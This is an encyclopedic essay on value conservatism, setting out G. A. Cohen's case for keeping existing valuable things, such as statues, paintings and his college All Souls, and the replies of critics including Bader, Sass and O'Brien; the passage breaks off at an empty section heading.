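# Conservatism about existing value: whether good things, and present values, should be kept when something better could replace them

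## What does it mean to conserve value rather than to promote it?

Value conservatism is the view in moral philosophy that we have a distinctive reason to keep existing valuable things, even when something somewhat better could replace them. These things include paintings and old buildings, but also friendships, colleges and customs. The view belongs to no political party, and its best-known defender, the Oxford philosopher G. A. Cohen, was a lifelong socialist. In *Rescuing conservatism*, Cohen (2011) argued for "a bias in favour of retaining what is of value", even when a replacement would have greater value.

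The usual opponents of this view think we should respond to value by promoting it, which means acting so that the world contains as much of it as possible. The two sides agree in most practical disputes. Both would save a cathedral from developers who want a car park, for example, but they would disagree if the cathedral stood on the only site where a slightly better one could be built.

### A statue and a slightly finer one

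Suppose a town owns a fine bronze statue. A sculptor offers to make a slightly better one, but no other bronze is for sale, so the town would have to melt down the statue it has. Many people feel that the town should hesitate, and that hesitating would be reasonable even if everyone agreed that the new statue would be better. Cohen gives a similar case in a passage that Nebel (2021) examines closely in *Conservatisms about the Valuable*.

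A bearer of value is the particular thing that is valuable, such as this statue. Its value is how good it is, and in what way. Two statues could be equally beautiful and still be separate bearers of beauty. If the town goes ahead, the amount of beauty in the square rises a little, but one bearer of beauty ceases to exist. Nebel illustrates the difference with an argument that some readers find in Plato's *Symposium*. The argument is that one person's beauty is the same as another's, so the proper object of love is beauty itself and not the people who have it. A lover who accepted this would not object to exchanging one beautiful person for another. Most of us would think that such a lover had missed something about love, though it is less clear that we should feel the same way about a bronze statue.

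It also matters why the statue is valuable. A thing has instrumental value when it is good for what it brings about, and final value when it is good for its own sake. Money has only instrumental value. Nebel imagines someone who picks up a ten-dollar bill that a stranger dropped, just as a ten-dollar bill flies out of their own pocket and into the stranger's hands. Neither person has anything to regret. If the town's statue were useful only as a landmark for giving directions, a better landmark would be a better thing to have. Sass, in *Value Conservatism and Its Challenge to Consequentialism*, therefore suggests limiting the view to things with final value, since it makes no sense to keep a mere tool when a better one is available.

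A thing could be good for its own sake because of its history. Philosophers long assumed that such value must depend on what the thing is like in itself, such as its shape or colour, and they used "intrinsic value" for both ideas. Christine Korsgaard separated them in 1983, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002) recounts. She distinguished whether we value something as an end or as a means from whether its value depends on its internal properties or on its relations to other things. Shelly Kagan's example of a thing valued for its history is the pen with which Abraham Lincoln signed the Emancipation Proclamation. *A Distinction in Value* (Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen 1999) gives the example of a dress that had belonged to Princess Diana. Even an exact copy of the dress would lack the connection to Diana that people value.

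An obvious objection is that people value the dress only as a means, because owning it or seeing it connects them with Diana. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen answer that a wish for connection may explain how people came to value the dress without implying that they value it only as a means. They compare the dress to an untouched wilderness, which would keep its value for us even if we could never visit it. They are less sure about a second objection, from Michael Zimmerman. A rare stamp has many relations to other things, and most of them, such as helping letters to arrive, do not make it good for its own sake. Zimmerman asks why rarity should be different. They grant that the objection is fair and leave it to a fuller theory of which things are good.

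If history can give a thing final value, the old statue may have value that the new one cannot have when it is unveiled. Perhaps the townspeople's grandparents paid for the old statue by subscription after a flood. That history might make it the better statue, and then there would be no puzzle. To keep the puzzle, we have to count the history in the old statue's favour and suppose that the new one is still slightly better.

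### Promoting and preserving

Some philosophers deny that objects such as statues and dresses can, strictly speaking, be good. W. D. Ross thought that only facts could have ultimate value. Others say that only states of affairs could, such as a statue's existing. This dispute affects the argument about replacement. People can bring about more or fewer good states of affairs, so if only good states matter, promotion looks like the natural response to value. But people can't promote a dress, though they can preserve it by mending it or keeping moths away.

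Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen think that the reduction to states gets the explanation backwards. If it is good that the dress exists, that is because the dress is good. They also point out that it is hard to say which state the admirer of the dress is supposed to value. It might be the dress's existence, or only its continued existence now that it exists. Or the admirer might doubt that the dress makes the world better, and think only that it would be bad if someone destroyed it on purpose. This last attitude is coherent and already conservative, because it gives a reason not to destroy the dress but no reason to have made it.

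They lean towards a pluralist view, taken from Marcia Baron, on which different values merit different responses. Sometimes the right response is to produce as much as possible, and sometimes it is to honour or protect a thing. To conserve value, in this sense, is to respond to a valuable thing by keeping it, whereas to promote value is to act so that there is more of it, whichever things have it. This pluralism allows for conserving, but it does not settle the town's choice, since someone who cherishes the old statue may also have good reason to want the better one made.

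The sharpest opposition to value conservatism comes from maximising consequentialism, the view that an act is permissible only if no available alternative would produce more value. Its implications for the statue depend on what counts as value. The classical utilitarians, Jeremy Bentham, John Stuart Mill and Henry Sidgwick, held that only pleasure is good in itself, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentialism* explains. For them the statue matters because people enjoy looking at it, so the town has to work out which option would give visitors more pleasure. But G. E. Moore's "ideal" utilitarianism also counts beauty and knowledge as goods. A follower of Moore can agree with Cohen that the statue is good for its own sake and still disagree with him about what to do with it.

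If the old statue has a value of 100, the new one has a value of 101, and nothing else changes, the maximiser must say that the town would act wrongly by keeping the old statue, not just that it may melt it. The same is true if the new statue has a value of 100.01. On this view, the town is free to choose only if the two values are exactly equal. Nebel notes that ideal utilitarians seem to face the same conclusion about a loving relationship when ending it would make way for a somewhat better one.

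One possible way out is to count the destruction of beautiful things as a vice, and vice as a further bad thing in the world. Nebel doubts that this works, because it is hard to see why someone who destroys a work only to replace it with a better one must be acting viciously, especially if the motive is to do the most good.

### What kind of reason?

The value conservative need only claim that the town has a pro tanto reason to keep its statue, meaning a reason that counts for something but that other reasons can outweigh. A promise to meet a friend for lunch is such a reason, and the need to help an injured stranger on the way outweighs it. So the town might be right to keep the old statue rather than accept a replacement worth 101, but right to melt it for one worth 150. Quigley (2024), in *Conservatism and Justified Attachment*, describes the view as a limited bias and distinguishes it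 from the view that the status quo should always be kept.

Cohen wrote that the bias holds "within limits", but it is hard to say where those limits fall, and Sass presses the question. An artist may destroy one painting as part of making a better one, and few of us would object. A country's constitution may have final value because it embodies the nation's ideals, yet it can still make sense to replace it when times change. The claim that some things are worth keeping even when better ones could replace them does not explain why these cases differ from the statue, so a value conservative needs some further account.

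Reasons also differ in whom they apply to. An agent-relative reason applies only to some people, because of their relation to the thing concerned, while an agent-neutral reason applies to everyone. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action*, Thomas Nagel drew an early version of this contrast in *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970), using the words "subjective" and "objective". The sculptor's widow, unlike a tourist, may have an agent-relative reason to save the old statue. Nearly everyone accepts that people may show some loyalty to what is theirs. The claim that the tourist also has a reason, simply because the statue exists and is good, is more surprising. Arguments for keeping things often start from agent-relative reasons and conclude that there are agent-neutral ones, but evidence for the first kind is weak evidence for the second.

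### Caution is a different thing

Many people who aren't value conservatives would still advise the town to keep its statue. Suppose the new statue would be worth 105, but there is a one-in-ten chance that the casting fails and leaves only worthless scrap. Melting the old statue then has an expected value of 94.5, while keeping it guarantees 100, so a maximiser would keep it. A maximiser would also keep it if the casting were certain to succeed but the work cost the town the equivalent of six points. Another reason to keep it is that the experts might be wrong about the hands.

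This sort of caution is also central to political conservatism in the tradition of Edmund Burke. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Conservatism* describes that tradition as "primarily an epistemic standpoint", one concerned with what reformers can know. On this view, change should be gradual because knowledge is imperfect and reforms have unintended consequences. A maximiser can accept this reasoning. Sass makes the same point with a historic building that has become a fire hazard. One can add the building's final value to its usefulness, do the same for a modern replacement, take repair costs into account, and choose the option with the higher total. This procedure gives the old building no extra weight for already being there.

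To find out whether any reason to keep the old statue is left over, we have to stipulate that the casting will succeed, that the metal and labour cost nothing, and that the new statue is better even after we subtract the grief of those who loved the old one. Sass runs a test of this kind with two buildings. The old one is valuable for its history and looks, and the new one for its convenience as an office. At first they are equal in value, with all costs and benefits counted. Sass suggests that it would still be fitting to regret destroying the old building more than missing the chance to build the new one. Then the new building becomes better by a tenth, a hundredth or a thousandth of a unit. If the reason to keep the old building was stronger when the two were equal, it would be odd for a thousandth of a unit to reverse that.

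The second step matters because a preference for the old building that gave way to any improvement, however small, would be only a tie-breaker, and a maximiser can have tie-breakers. The value conservative needs a reason to keep the building even at some real loss of value. But people asked to suppose that the old building is worth less may agree aloud while still privately rating it higher. If they do, their reluctance to replace it is no evidence against the maximiser.

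Real choices are never this clean, but the distinction still affects in practice how people respond to evidence. A town that objects to the new statue only out of caution will drop its objection once it has seen a finished cast and has a guarantee from the foundry. A value conservative can look at the same cast, agree that the new statue is better, and still think there is some reason to leave the old one where it is.

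### From statues to values

A society also has a value system, which consists of the things it values, its practices of valuing them, and the standards by which it judges them. Value drift is change over time in what people or their successors value. Our successors are whoever inherits our position, whether later human generations or beings of some other kind. Drift can be for the better. A gentleman of 1700 who would have fought a duel over an insult might find his descendants contemptible for refusing to, but they would probably be right.

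There are ordinary reasons for caution here too, since values can get worse and we may be poor judges of which changes are improvements. But we can set those doubts aside, as with the statue, and assume that our successors' values would be better than ours. If we may keep a statue when a better one could replace it, may we also keep our values when better ones could replace them? The cases differ in at least one way, because the town can judge both statues by a single standard of beauty, while a value system includes the standards its holders would use to judge its replacement.

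## What did G. A. Cohen argue?

Cohen developed his case for conserving valuable things while his own college, All Souls, an Oxford college with fellows but no undergraduates, was considering a proposal to accept outside money. According to Otsuka (2012), in his *Editor's Preface* to a posthumous collection of Cohen's essays, this proposal led Cohen to set down what he thought conservatives get right.

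A draft called "A Truth in Conservatism" was circulating by November 2007. In late March 2009 Cohen sent a finished version to the editors of a festschrift, a book of essays in honour of the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, and he died later that year. In the version published in the festschrift in 2011, Cohen had replaced All Souls with a fictional liberal arts college because he feared readers would mock the argument as a parochial plea from a member of an elite establishment. For the version in the collection *Finding Oneself in the Other* (2012), Otsuka restored All Souls and a short section on identity and tradition that Cohen had cut, remarking that he was himself preserving a thing of value that might otherwise be lost.

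### A Marxist and his college

Cohen's worry about mockery is understandable. Sypnowich (2024) recounts in *G. A. Cohen* that he grew up in a Jewish communist community in working-class Montreal and got a straight A in "History of Class Struggle" at the age of eight. He made his name with a defence of Marx's theory of history, and he was already a well-known socialist when he took up a chair at All Souls in 1985. Cohen saw the comedy in this and opened the paper with a joke in which someone asks him how many fellows of All Souls it takes to change a light bulb, and he answers, "Change?!?"

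Cohen didn't think that his socialism and his conservatism conflicted. He still firmly opposed the British Conservative Party, partly because its politicians regularly sacrificed things many of them cherished in order to protect great wealth. A market gives owners a constant reason to replace whatever exists with whatever pays better, so someone who loves old pubs, small shops or independent colleges may object to capitalism. McPherson, in *Existential Conservatism*, cites Cohen as proof that a person can take an appreciative stance towards the world as it is without being a political conservative.

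This explains how a socialist could be a conservative in Cohen's sense, but not why anyone should be one. His case for being one depends on his view of what it is to value something.

### Particular valuing, personal valuing and accepting the given

Cohen focused mostly on particular valuing, in which we care about a certain thing itself and not only about how good it is. Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu (2013), in *Cohen's Conservatism and Human Enhancement*, illustrate this by imagining that Michelangelo could destroy his *David* and reuse its unique material for a statue of Eve that everyone agrees would be more beautiful. On Cohen's view we should still keep the *David*, and even someone who has never been to Florence would have reason to keep it.

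Personal valuing means valuing a thing because of its special relation to oneself, even if it has little other value. A woman may keep her wedding dress and refuse to exchange it for a finer one, although she knows that nobody else would want it. Cohen seems to have held this attitude strongly. Sypnowich reports a conversation in which his daughter Sarah raised the spiritual ideal of loving everyone equally. Cohen insisted that love should have a hierarchy with one's family at the top, and she remembers him as "attached to being attached".

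Cohen's claim about particular valuing is the more controversial one, but in practice the two kinds of valuing often go together. Pugh and colleagues describe a family with an old, arthritic dog called Jessie, whom they could put down to make room for a livelier puppy. If they refuse, it may be because they value Jessie as the particular dog she is, because of their years with her, or both.

To separate personal valuing from particular valuing, Pugh and colleagues change the story about Michelangelo. There is now enough material for both statues, so he makes the Eve and the *David* survives. He then announces an idea for a still better statue that would require destroying the Eve. The case for sparing the Eve seems much weaker than the case for sparing the *David*, even though both are beautiful statues that already exist. The obvious difference is that people have admired the *David* for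 centuries. They conclude that personal valuing, which often rests on shared history, typically gives stronger reasons than particular valuing does.

The comparison is imperfect, because a statue finished this morning is a bit like a draft, and we generally let artists throw away their drafts. But it is still a problem for Cohen, since most of his readers' intuitions concern things that are old and loved, as is All Souls, of which Cohen was a member.

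The third idea, accepting the given, is that some things should be accepted as they are and not treated as material to be improved. Cohen imagined a man who surveys his own body and steadily replaces the defective bits of flesh, including some of his brain, with perfect artificial substitutes. He called this "a ghastly scenario" and thought our reaction to it shows that everybody is conservative to some degree. The trouble seems to be the man's attitude of control, and it would remain even if none of the lost parts had been especially valuable.

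Cohen discussed this idea more briefly, but he thought it had something in common with the other two. He wrote, in terms borrowed from Hegel, that in all three "the subject is at peace with the object."

### The argument from cherishing

Cohen's main argument concerns particular valuing, and it has roughly this form:

1. A thing that is valuable in itself deserves to be cherished.
2. We do not regard a thing as deserving to be cherished if we have no reason to regret its destruction as such.
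3. People who care only about value never have reason to regret the destruction of a valuable thing as such.
4. So we should not care only about value, and we are right to be biased in favour of the valuable things that exist.

The third premise is close to true by definition. Suppose a fire destroys a painting by Tintoretto. People who care only about value will regret this if nothing takes the painting's place, because the world then contains less beauty. But if the fire somehow brings them a slightly better Picasso, they have nothing to regret, because there is no net loss of value.

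Cohen supported the second premise with an observation about how we speak. Someone who acquires something valuable can sensibly say, "I shall value this until something better comes along," but it would be strange to say the same with "cherish". That sentence might correctly predict how the speaker's feelings will change, but it could not express a decision to cherish the thing. Cohen seems to be right about the word. Someone who would happily exchange the Tintoretto for the Picasso does not cherish the Tintoretto, however much they enjoy looking at it.

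A critic should instead challenge the first premise. Requiring everyone to cherish every valuable thing would be absurd, since there are far too many. On a weaker and more plausible reading, every valuable thing is worthy of being cherished, so a person who does cherish it is making no mistake. The critic can still reply that paintings deserve admiration and care, but that cherishing is for friends, family and perhaps wedding dresses. On this view, people may be lucky to become attached to a painting even though the painting does not merit attachment.

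Cohen answered that someone who would happily make the exchange is treating the Tintoretto as a mere vessel for beauty, much as we treat a banknote as a vessel for purchasing power. This should trouble an opponent who agrees that the painting is good for its own sake, but not a classical utilitarian, who doesn't accept that paintings are valuable in themselves.

There is also a gap between the premises, which are about regret, and the conclusion, which is about what we should favour when we act. A family that puts Jessie down when she is blind and in pain may deeply regret her death and still be right to do it. To close the gap, Cohen needs to add that a reason to regret destroying something is also a reason not to destroy it. This seems plausible, but it leaves open how strong the reason is.

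Cohen compared adding ten units of value but destroying five in the process with adding five units and destroying nothing. Suppose a gallery has pictures worth 20 units in total. Either course would leave it with 25, so a maximiser has no preference between them. Cohen preferred the second, which keeps everything the gallery already had. The second course also adds a new picture, so he was not objecting to new things as such.

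If we raise the ten units to ten and a half, the destructive course brings a net gain of 5.5 against 5. A conservative might still decline it and forgo half a unit of value, so conservation would be more than a tie-breaker. Cohen admitted that his view has this consequence, and called conservatism "an expensive taste" because conservatives give up value to avoid giving up things that have value. *Conservatism Reconsidered* (2021) argues that a maximiser could explain our judgements about most of Cohen's own cases without appealing to conservatism.

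### What it takes to destroy a college

It's harder to say when a college has ceased to exist than when a painting has. A college's fellows retire, its roofs wear out and its rules change, and we still call it the same college. Cohen wrote that he wanted All Souls to remain "what (but not therefore exactly *as*) it is". He was using "identity" in a loose social and cultural sense, in which a college can change a great deal without losing its identity.

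Pugh and colleagues try to say which changes are harmless. All Souls survived the move from quills to typewriters and then to computers, they suggest, but turning the chapel into a gym would threaten its identity. They judge changes by continuity of form and function, giving more weight to features that have been important in the college's history. They argue that the speed of a change does not determine whether it is harmful. A glass tower in the middle of the main quad would be just as incongruous if the builders took decades over it, whereas electricians could install discreet wiring in a week without harm. They accept that continuity is a matter of degree and that there will be many borderline cases.

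Cohen was also concerned with an institution's central conception of itself. Suppose that All Souls remade itself as a more productive research centre, with funders who had a say in its plans. The buildings, the name and most of the fellows might survive. But if independence had been central to the college's conception of itself, then on Cohen's view the fellows would have failed to conserve the college and would have replaced it with a different valuable institution.

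It is unclear who decides what is central. In 1900 a fellow might have believed that an all-male membership was central to All Souls, yet the college seems to be the same college today without it. A conservative could reply that the fellow was mistaken about what mattered, or that excluding women was unjust and so had no claim to survive. To defend the first reply, the conservative needs a test of what is central other than the members' own opinion, and it is hard to see what that would be.

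People can also fail to conserve a thing by doing nothing. If the fellows let the library roof fall in, they fail to conserve the library without breaking any rule against destroying it. Cohen took this to show that his view differs from the familiar idea that certain acts, such as killing or breaking promises, are forbidden even when they would do some good. Bader (2013), in a review of Cohen's *Finding Oneself in the Other*, points out that conservatism sometimes requires us to act to preserve a thing.

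### How much extra weight?

Bader distinguishes two ways to understand the bias. Either an existing thing has additional value because it exists, or it has no additional value but responding properly to its value means favouring it. Bader thinks Cohen wanted the first, partly because Cohen hoped to keep his view compatible with consequentialism.

If so, we can write the view as a formula. Let *x* be the value that an existing thing has apart from the bias, let *y* be the value of its proposed replacement, and let Δ(*x*) be the extra weight that the existing thing gets. We should replace the thing only if

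*y* − *x* > Δ(*x*).

Suppose All Souls has a value of 100 and the extra weight is 15. If a reformed college would have a value of 110, the gain is only 10, so the fellows should keep the college they have. If it would have a value of 130, the gain is 30, so they should reform it, though they would still have reason to regret what they had lost. A maximiser, for whom the extra weight is always zero, would reform the college in both cases.

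These numbers are made up, and Cohen declined to suggest real ones. He said that philosophers like him care more about which ingredients should go into the cake than about their proportions. Harry (2007), in *The Truth in Conservatism*, a post on the blog Crooked Timber, objected that the weight of one value against another is surely a philosophical question, and that people need such results when deciding how to act. The philosopher Thomas Hurka replied in the comments that Cohen had conflated two claims. He said that philosophers do discuss in general terms how values compare, and can at least rule out extreme weightings, such as a cake that is 99% sugar, but may be no better than anyone else at exact comparisons.

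Hurka's distinction is helpful, but Cohen left open both the size of the extra weight and how it depends on a thing's value. Bader raises the second question. Suppose that every valuable thing gets the same extra 15, and that we can save either All Souls, worth 100, or ten cottages, worth 8 each, from a flood. Without the bias we should save the college, since the cottages are worth only 80 in total. With it, the college counts for 115 and the cottages for 230, so we should save the cottages. If the extra weight instead rises more than proportionally with value, we might have to save one great thing rather than many modest things that are worth more in total. Nothing Cohen said about cherishing implies either result, but a conservative has to accept one of them or make the extra weight strictly proportional to value.

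Bader's more serious objection is that the replacement will also exist once we have made it. Take the reform that would raise All Souls from 100 to 110. Beforehand, the fellows compare a loss of 115 with a gain of 110 and decide against it. If they go ahead anyway, the reformed college then exists, so it gets its own extra 15 and counts for 125. Looking back, they should be pleased with the change, even though they were right to oppose it beforehand.

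The same feature can excuse a bad choice. Suppose the fellows could have either the reform worth 110 or another worth 120. By the formula, they should choose the second, because its gain of 20 exceeds 15, and reject the first. But if they choose the first anyway, moving to the second would then gain only 10, so they should stay where they are and no longer have a mistake to correct. Some people may find this acceptable, since we become loyal to things we should never have started. But it is awkward for a view that gives a thing extra weight because it exists, not because we are loyal to it.

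Bader also wonders whether existing adds to the disvalue of a bad thing, if it adds to the value of a good one. An ugly office block worth −10 might then count as −15, so replacing it with one worth −14 would look like an improvement. Once built, the new block would count as −19, and one worth −18 would look better. A town that kept doing this would become steadily uglier, even though each new block seemed better than the one it replaced. Cohen could avoid this by applying the bias only to good things, but he did not say why it should be limited to them.

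Bader thinks the underlying mistake is treating the bias as extra value at all. Cohen wanted to say that the bearers of value matter, not only the value they bear, and adding 15 to a total does not express that. Bader finds it more promising to say that existing things have a status we must respect. Quigley and others have looked elsewhere for the source of the reason to keep existing things.

### Injustice and the future

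Cohen's conservatism applies only to things that have value. Injustice has none, so the fact that an unjust practice is old does not count in its favour. This rules out a conservative defence of slavery, but it doesn't settle what to do about valuable things that depend on injustice, such as a magnificent garden that only forced labour can maintain. Pugh and colleagues report that, for these cases, Cohen held that justice always trumps the conservative bias.

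That may be a larger concession than it looks, because Cohen thought that justice requires a great deal. He was a luck egalitarian, which means roughly that he thought it unfair for some people to be worse off than others through bad luck. Pugh and colleagues note that inborn talent is a matter of luck, so justice might require us to alter people's genes, which goes against accepting the given. McPherson concludes that Cohen's egalitarianism conflicts with his conservatism. Cohen could answer that there is no contradiction, since he said which of the two takes priority. But his conservatism will affect what we should do less often if justice requires a great deal.

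His own college, All Souls, might be an example. One commenter on Harry's post found it strange that a Marxist would praise the college's independence when, as Cohen acknowledged in a footnote, that independence depended on its investments. If a just society would not allow a small group of scholars to live on rents, Cohen's principles would require the college to change.

He also extended the bias to some things that do not exist yet. If builders will certainly finish a cathedral next year, anyone who plans to demolish it the year after for a slightly better one is already treating it as dispensable. On Bader's reading, the bias applies to anything that will exist whichever option we choose. Suppose that an old bridge is certain to collapse this winter and that a particular stone bridge is certain to replace it. Both bridges then get the extra weight, and if the weights are equal, the bias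 gives us no reason to regret the change.

Now suppose the replacement will be either a stone bridge or a steel one, and we can choose which. Neither new bridge is certain to exist, but it is certain that one of them will. It would be odd if having this choice gave us a new reason for regret. But if it doesn't, then all that matters is that some bridge will replace the old one, and Bader objects that this has little to do with valuing particular things.

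One difficulty that Cohen acknowledged comes from the philosopher Anca Gheaus, who described a creator who prefers making new valuable things to keeping old ones. An example would be a sculptor who melts down her bronzes every spring to cast new ones that are just as good. She is not a maximiser, because she doesn't expect the new bronzes to be better, and she may care about sculpture as much as any museum curator does. Cohen could say that she doesn't cherish the bronzes she melts, and she might agree but add that she cherishes making them. If her attitude is as reasonable as the curator's, the argument from cherishing shows at most that we are permitted to favour existing things, and Cohen needs a further argument to show that the sculptor has a reason to stop.

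## Can someone who only maximises value explain the same judgements?

A maximiser who wants to keep the old statue can deny that the new one is better. Sass and the philosopher David O'Brien, in *Conservatism Reconsidered*, point out that history, rarity and distinctive character can add to a thing's final value. Once we count these, many of the replacements in Cohen's cases may be worse than what they replace. Sass suggests that the old customs of All Souls may be good for their own sake and also keep up the fellows' morale. If so, the college could be worth less without them even if it produced more research.

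This explanation is hard to reject because it uses the conservative's own evidence. If a conservative wants to keep a building because two kings made peace there, the maximiser can agree and count that history as part of the building's value. The maximiser also has a rule for when to stop keeping things, and Cohen never gave one.

The conservative can stipulate that the totals already include all of this, as in Sass's example of the historic building and its slightly better replacement. But people may still privately rate the old building higher, and Sass gives the maximiser a principle that would explain why. Perhaps the strength of a reason always matches the amount of value at stake, and perhaps this is part of our ordinary concept of value. If so, feeling a stronger reason to keep the old building is just judging it more valuable. Sass thinks this principle is simple and plausible enough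 that it may be up to the conservative to refute it.

### Regret for the lesser good

Cohen's argument from cherishing relied on the claim that people who care only about value have nothing to regret when a slightly better Picasso replaces a Tintoretto. One reply, which O'Brien uses, is that the two paintings may have different kinds of value. A maximiser could then approve of the exchange and still regret losing what was distinctive about the Tintoretto.

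The philosopher Michael Stocker argued that regret for a lesser good makes sense only when that good differs in kind from the greater one. Johnson (1996) explains the reasoning with a choice between two holidays. If both offer the same kind of pleasure, the more pleasant holiday provides everything the other would have, so there is nothing to regret.

Hurka (1996), defending his own article against critics, argues that we can regret losing a lesser good even if it is the same kind of good as the greater one, as long as the two are separate instances. If we give someone ten units of pleasure when we could have given them five, the ten include the five. But if we give ten units to Beth when we could have given five to Alan, Alan's five are missing from the result, and we can regret that. Hurka thinks the same is true of pleasures at different times, or of the pleasure of eating bagels and the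 pleasure of discussing philosophy. This follows from a more general view that we should care about each good in proportion to its value. Before we choose, we should want the greater good more but also want the lesser one to some degree, and afterwards that weaker desire remains as regret.

Hooker (1996) found this argument conclusive, but Johnson did not. Johnson asked why it should matter that the missing pleasure was Alan's if it is rational only to produce the best total. Hurka answers that the argument is about which feelings are fitting responses to good things, and that this does not depend on any theory of right action. That seems correct, because someone can believe both that we should always act to produce the most value and that each good thing we lose deserves some regret. If so, Cohen's premise is true only of people whose feelings depend only on the net total, and a maximiser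 need not be one of them.

However, Hurka's kind of regret is not biased towards what exists. Suppose the old statue is worth 100 and the new one 101. If the town melts the old statue, it should feel regret in proportion to 100, and if it keeps the old statue, it should feel regret in proportion to 101 for the statue it never had. Most people would regret losing the old statue more than never having the new one.

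The philosopher Richard Chappell, who has called Cohen's view the best objection to utilitarianism he ever encountered, made this point in the comments on his post *Cohen-Conservatism revisited* (2008). Someone choosing between the two paintings in advance could happily take the Picasso. "The Tintoretto is easy to pass up," he wrote, but it is hard to give up once you have it. Similarly, a person might take a better-paid job over one that would bring more friends, but giving up an existing friend for money is very different. Passing something up and giving it up involve the same kinds of value, so a difference in kind can't explain why giving it up is harder.

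Sass also argues from regret. We would worry about an executive who grieved over an old office after moving to a slightly better one, even if the old office had supported an enormous amount of economic activity. But if a painter turned a good painting into a great one, it would be nasty to reproach an art lover for crying over the good one. Sass concludes that the strength of fitting regret depends on more than the amount of value lost. The comparison is less damaging to the maximiser than it looks, because the office is valuable only for what people can do in it, and they can do all of that in the better office. The good painting was valuable for its own sake and is gone.

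### Reasons to keep and reasons to create

Sass's main answer to the maximiser is that a reason to keep a thing can be stronger than a reason to create something just like it. Suppose our reason to keep an old building has a strength of 98, but our reason to create it, if it did not exist, would have a strength of only 90. For a modern building, both reasons have a strength of 95. If neither building existed, we should build the modern one. But if the old one exists, we should keep it, because the reason to keep it (98) is stronger than the reason to create its replacement (95).

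Whether the old building is the less valuable one depends on how value relates to these reasons. If a thing's value corresponds to our reason to create it, the modern building is better by 5. If value corresponds to the average of the two reasons, the old building scores 94 and the modern one 95. But if value corresponds only to our reason to keep a thing, the old building is better by 3, and keeping it is consistent with maximising value. Sass rejects this last possibility because maximisers usually think of value as what it is desirable to bring into existence.

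To show that our reasons follow this pattern, Sass imagines a town that could demolish its cathedral to build a theme park. The park would bring in money and give local children something to do, but many of us would still keep the cathedral. Now suppose the town has no cathedral and must choose between building one and building the park. The new cathedral would one day have the same historical significance as the old one, and planning rules would delay the park's opening until that day. Here it seems more reasonable to build the park. The contrast may be starker with a war memorial. Tearing one down for a theme park would be a gross insult to the dead, but a town without one might reasonably build the park and put up a smaller memorial.

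The memorial is a vivid example, but our judgement about it may not come from conservatism. Bereaved families would suffer if the town tore the memorial down, and a maximiser counts their suffering. Many people also think we owe respect to the dead, whatever they think about preserving objects. The cathedral is a better test because Sass tries to make the histories equal. Even so, readers have to imagine caring as much about a cathedral several centuries in the future as about one they can walk into, and few of us can be sure we have done so.

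Sass explains the asymmetry in terms of respect for a cultural heritage, meaning a willingness to give it due weight when we decide what to do. Destroying old monuments shows disrespect for a heritage, but a town doesn't show more respect by putting up as many new ones as it can. Sass also considers an alternative explanation, that a good life includes some connection with such a heritage, so a person who ignored every museum and local tradition would be missing something.

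Both explanations make the view narrower than Cohen's, because they give us reason to keep things that put us in touch with a shared past, but not a fine new statue. Sass admits that the view offers no simple test of how significant a thing must be. A building whose only claim to significance is being 150 years old might have to make way for a hotel, while one where diplomats signed an important treaty might not.

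The maximiser can reply that existing must itself add value. According to *Cohen-Conservatism revisited*, someone put a similar point to Cohen at a workshop in 2008. If it is reasonable to prefer the less valuable thing, some feature must make it reasonable, and that feature looks like a further source of value. This follows directly if being valuable just means being something we have reason to favour. Chappell suggested that Cohen could define value more narrowly, by the reasons anyone would have from a detached point of view, and exclude our more particular reasons.

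Sass answers differently, arguing that philosophers do not usually think of existence as a property that things have, and that it would be strange if existing added value to a cathedral but none to a cinema or a spell of happiness. But a maximiser can avoid this problem by counting disrespect for a heritage as bad and trying to minimise it. Sass replies that the theory would then lose the simplicity that made it attractive. That is a fair point, but in making it Sass concedes that a maximiser who is willing to complicate the theory might reach the conservative's verdicts.

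### Mirrored Histories

O'Brien looked for a case in which the maximiser could not appeal to history or rarity. In his Mirrored Histories, as Quigley describes them, the past and the future both go on for ever. In one history, a valuable thing has always existed until a time *t*, when it ceases to exist. In the other, the same thing comes into existence at *t* and lasts for ever. It exists for equally long in both, so the total value is the same, but only the first history contains a loss. Readers who distrust sums over infinite time can imagine two histories of two thousand years each, with the thing existing for the first thousand years in one and the last thousand in the other.

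O'Brien claims that if the second history seems better, even when we set aside our own interests, that supports conservatism unless something else explains why it seems better. To explain this judgement, conservatism has to cover more than what exists today. According to Quigley, one of O'Brien's formulations favours any valuable thing that exists independently of what anyone does, including the future things that Cohen also wanted to protect.

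O'Brien tests several other explanations of the preference. One is that we prefer good things to be in our future, much as we would prefer a painful operation to be over. We can remove this bias by placing both histories entirely in the past and asking which one we should hope took place. Another explanation is that we want to live alongside the valuable thing. O'Brien answers this with a variant in which the thing exists throughout the chooser's life. Either it came into existence just before the chooser became conscious, or it will cease to exist just after the chooser loses consciousness.

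The preference might also be for a history that improves over time, as people like a story to end well. To keep both histories from improving or declining, we can suppose that some distant creatures feel slightly more pleasure whenever the thing is absent, just enough to keep total value constant. These changes in pleasure should not trigger conservative feelings because, as Nebel notes, we see no reason to prolong a pleasant sensation when a better one could replace it.

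Or it may seem a waste that the thing ends when it could have lasted. But the second history can contain just as much waste, if someone could have made the thing much earlier and didn't bother. Finally, we may be welcoming the arrival of something new, which happens only in the second history. But in the two-thousand-year version, we can add an arrival to the first history by supposing that someone makes the thing at the very start of that history.

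If the preference survives each of these changes, no single explanation accounts for it, though several together might. Making every change at once would test that, but the case would become so strange that few people could trust their reactions to it.

Quigley accepts that O'Brien has isolated a conservative intuition but thinks it is too abstract to explain much. Cohen claimed that every sane person is conservative to some degree, but Quigley is not sure we would doubt the sanity of someone who saw no difference between the two histories. So this faint preference seems unlikely to be what makes people recoil from melting down a statue.

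A participant in the workshop that Chappell described raised a related doubt. They observed that we feel no urge to cherish things too far away for anything ever to pass between them and us, and no regret on being told that God has replaced them with better ones. This suggests that we care about having some connection with a thing, rather than about the fact that it exists.

Chappell offered a counterexample, an Antarctic lake that has been frozen over for thousands of years and contains unknown organisms. Exposing the organisms to radiation might make them more interesting, but the idea seems repugnant even though nobody had any connection with the lake beforehand. He then wondered whether our interference itself creates the connection, since it seems less bad for God to change the lake before anyone has discovered it. If so, we should be indifferent between the Mirrored Histories as long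 as nobody interferes with anything in either.

### Objecting only to destruction

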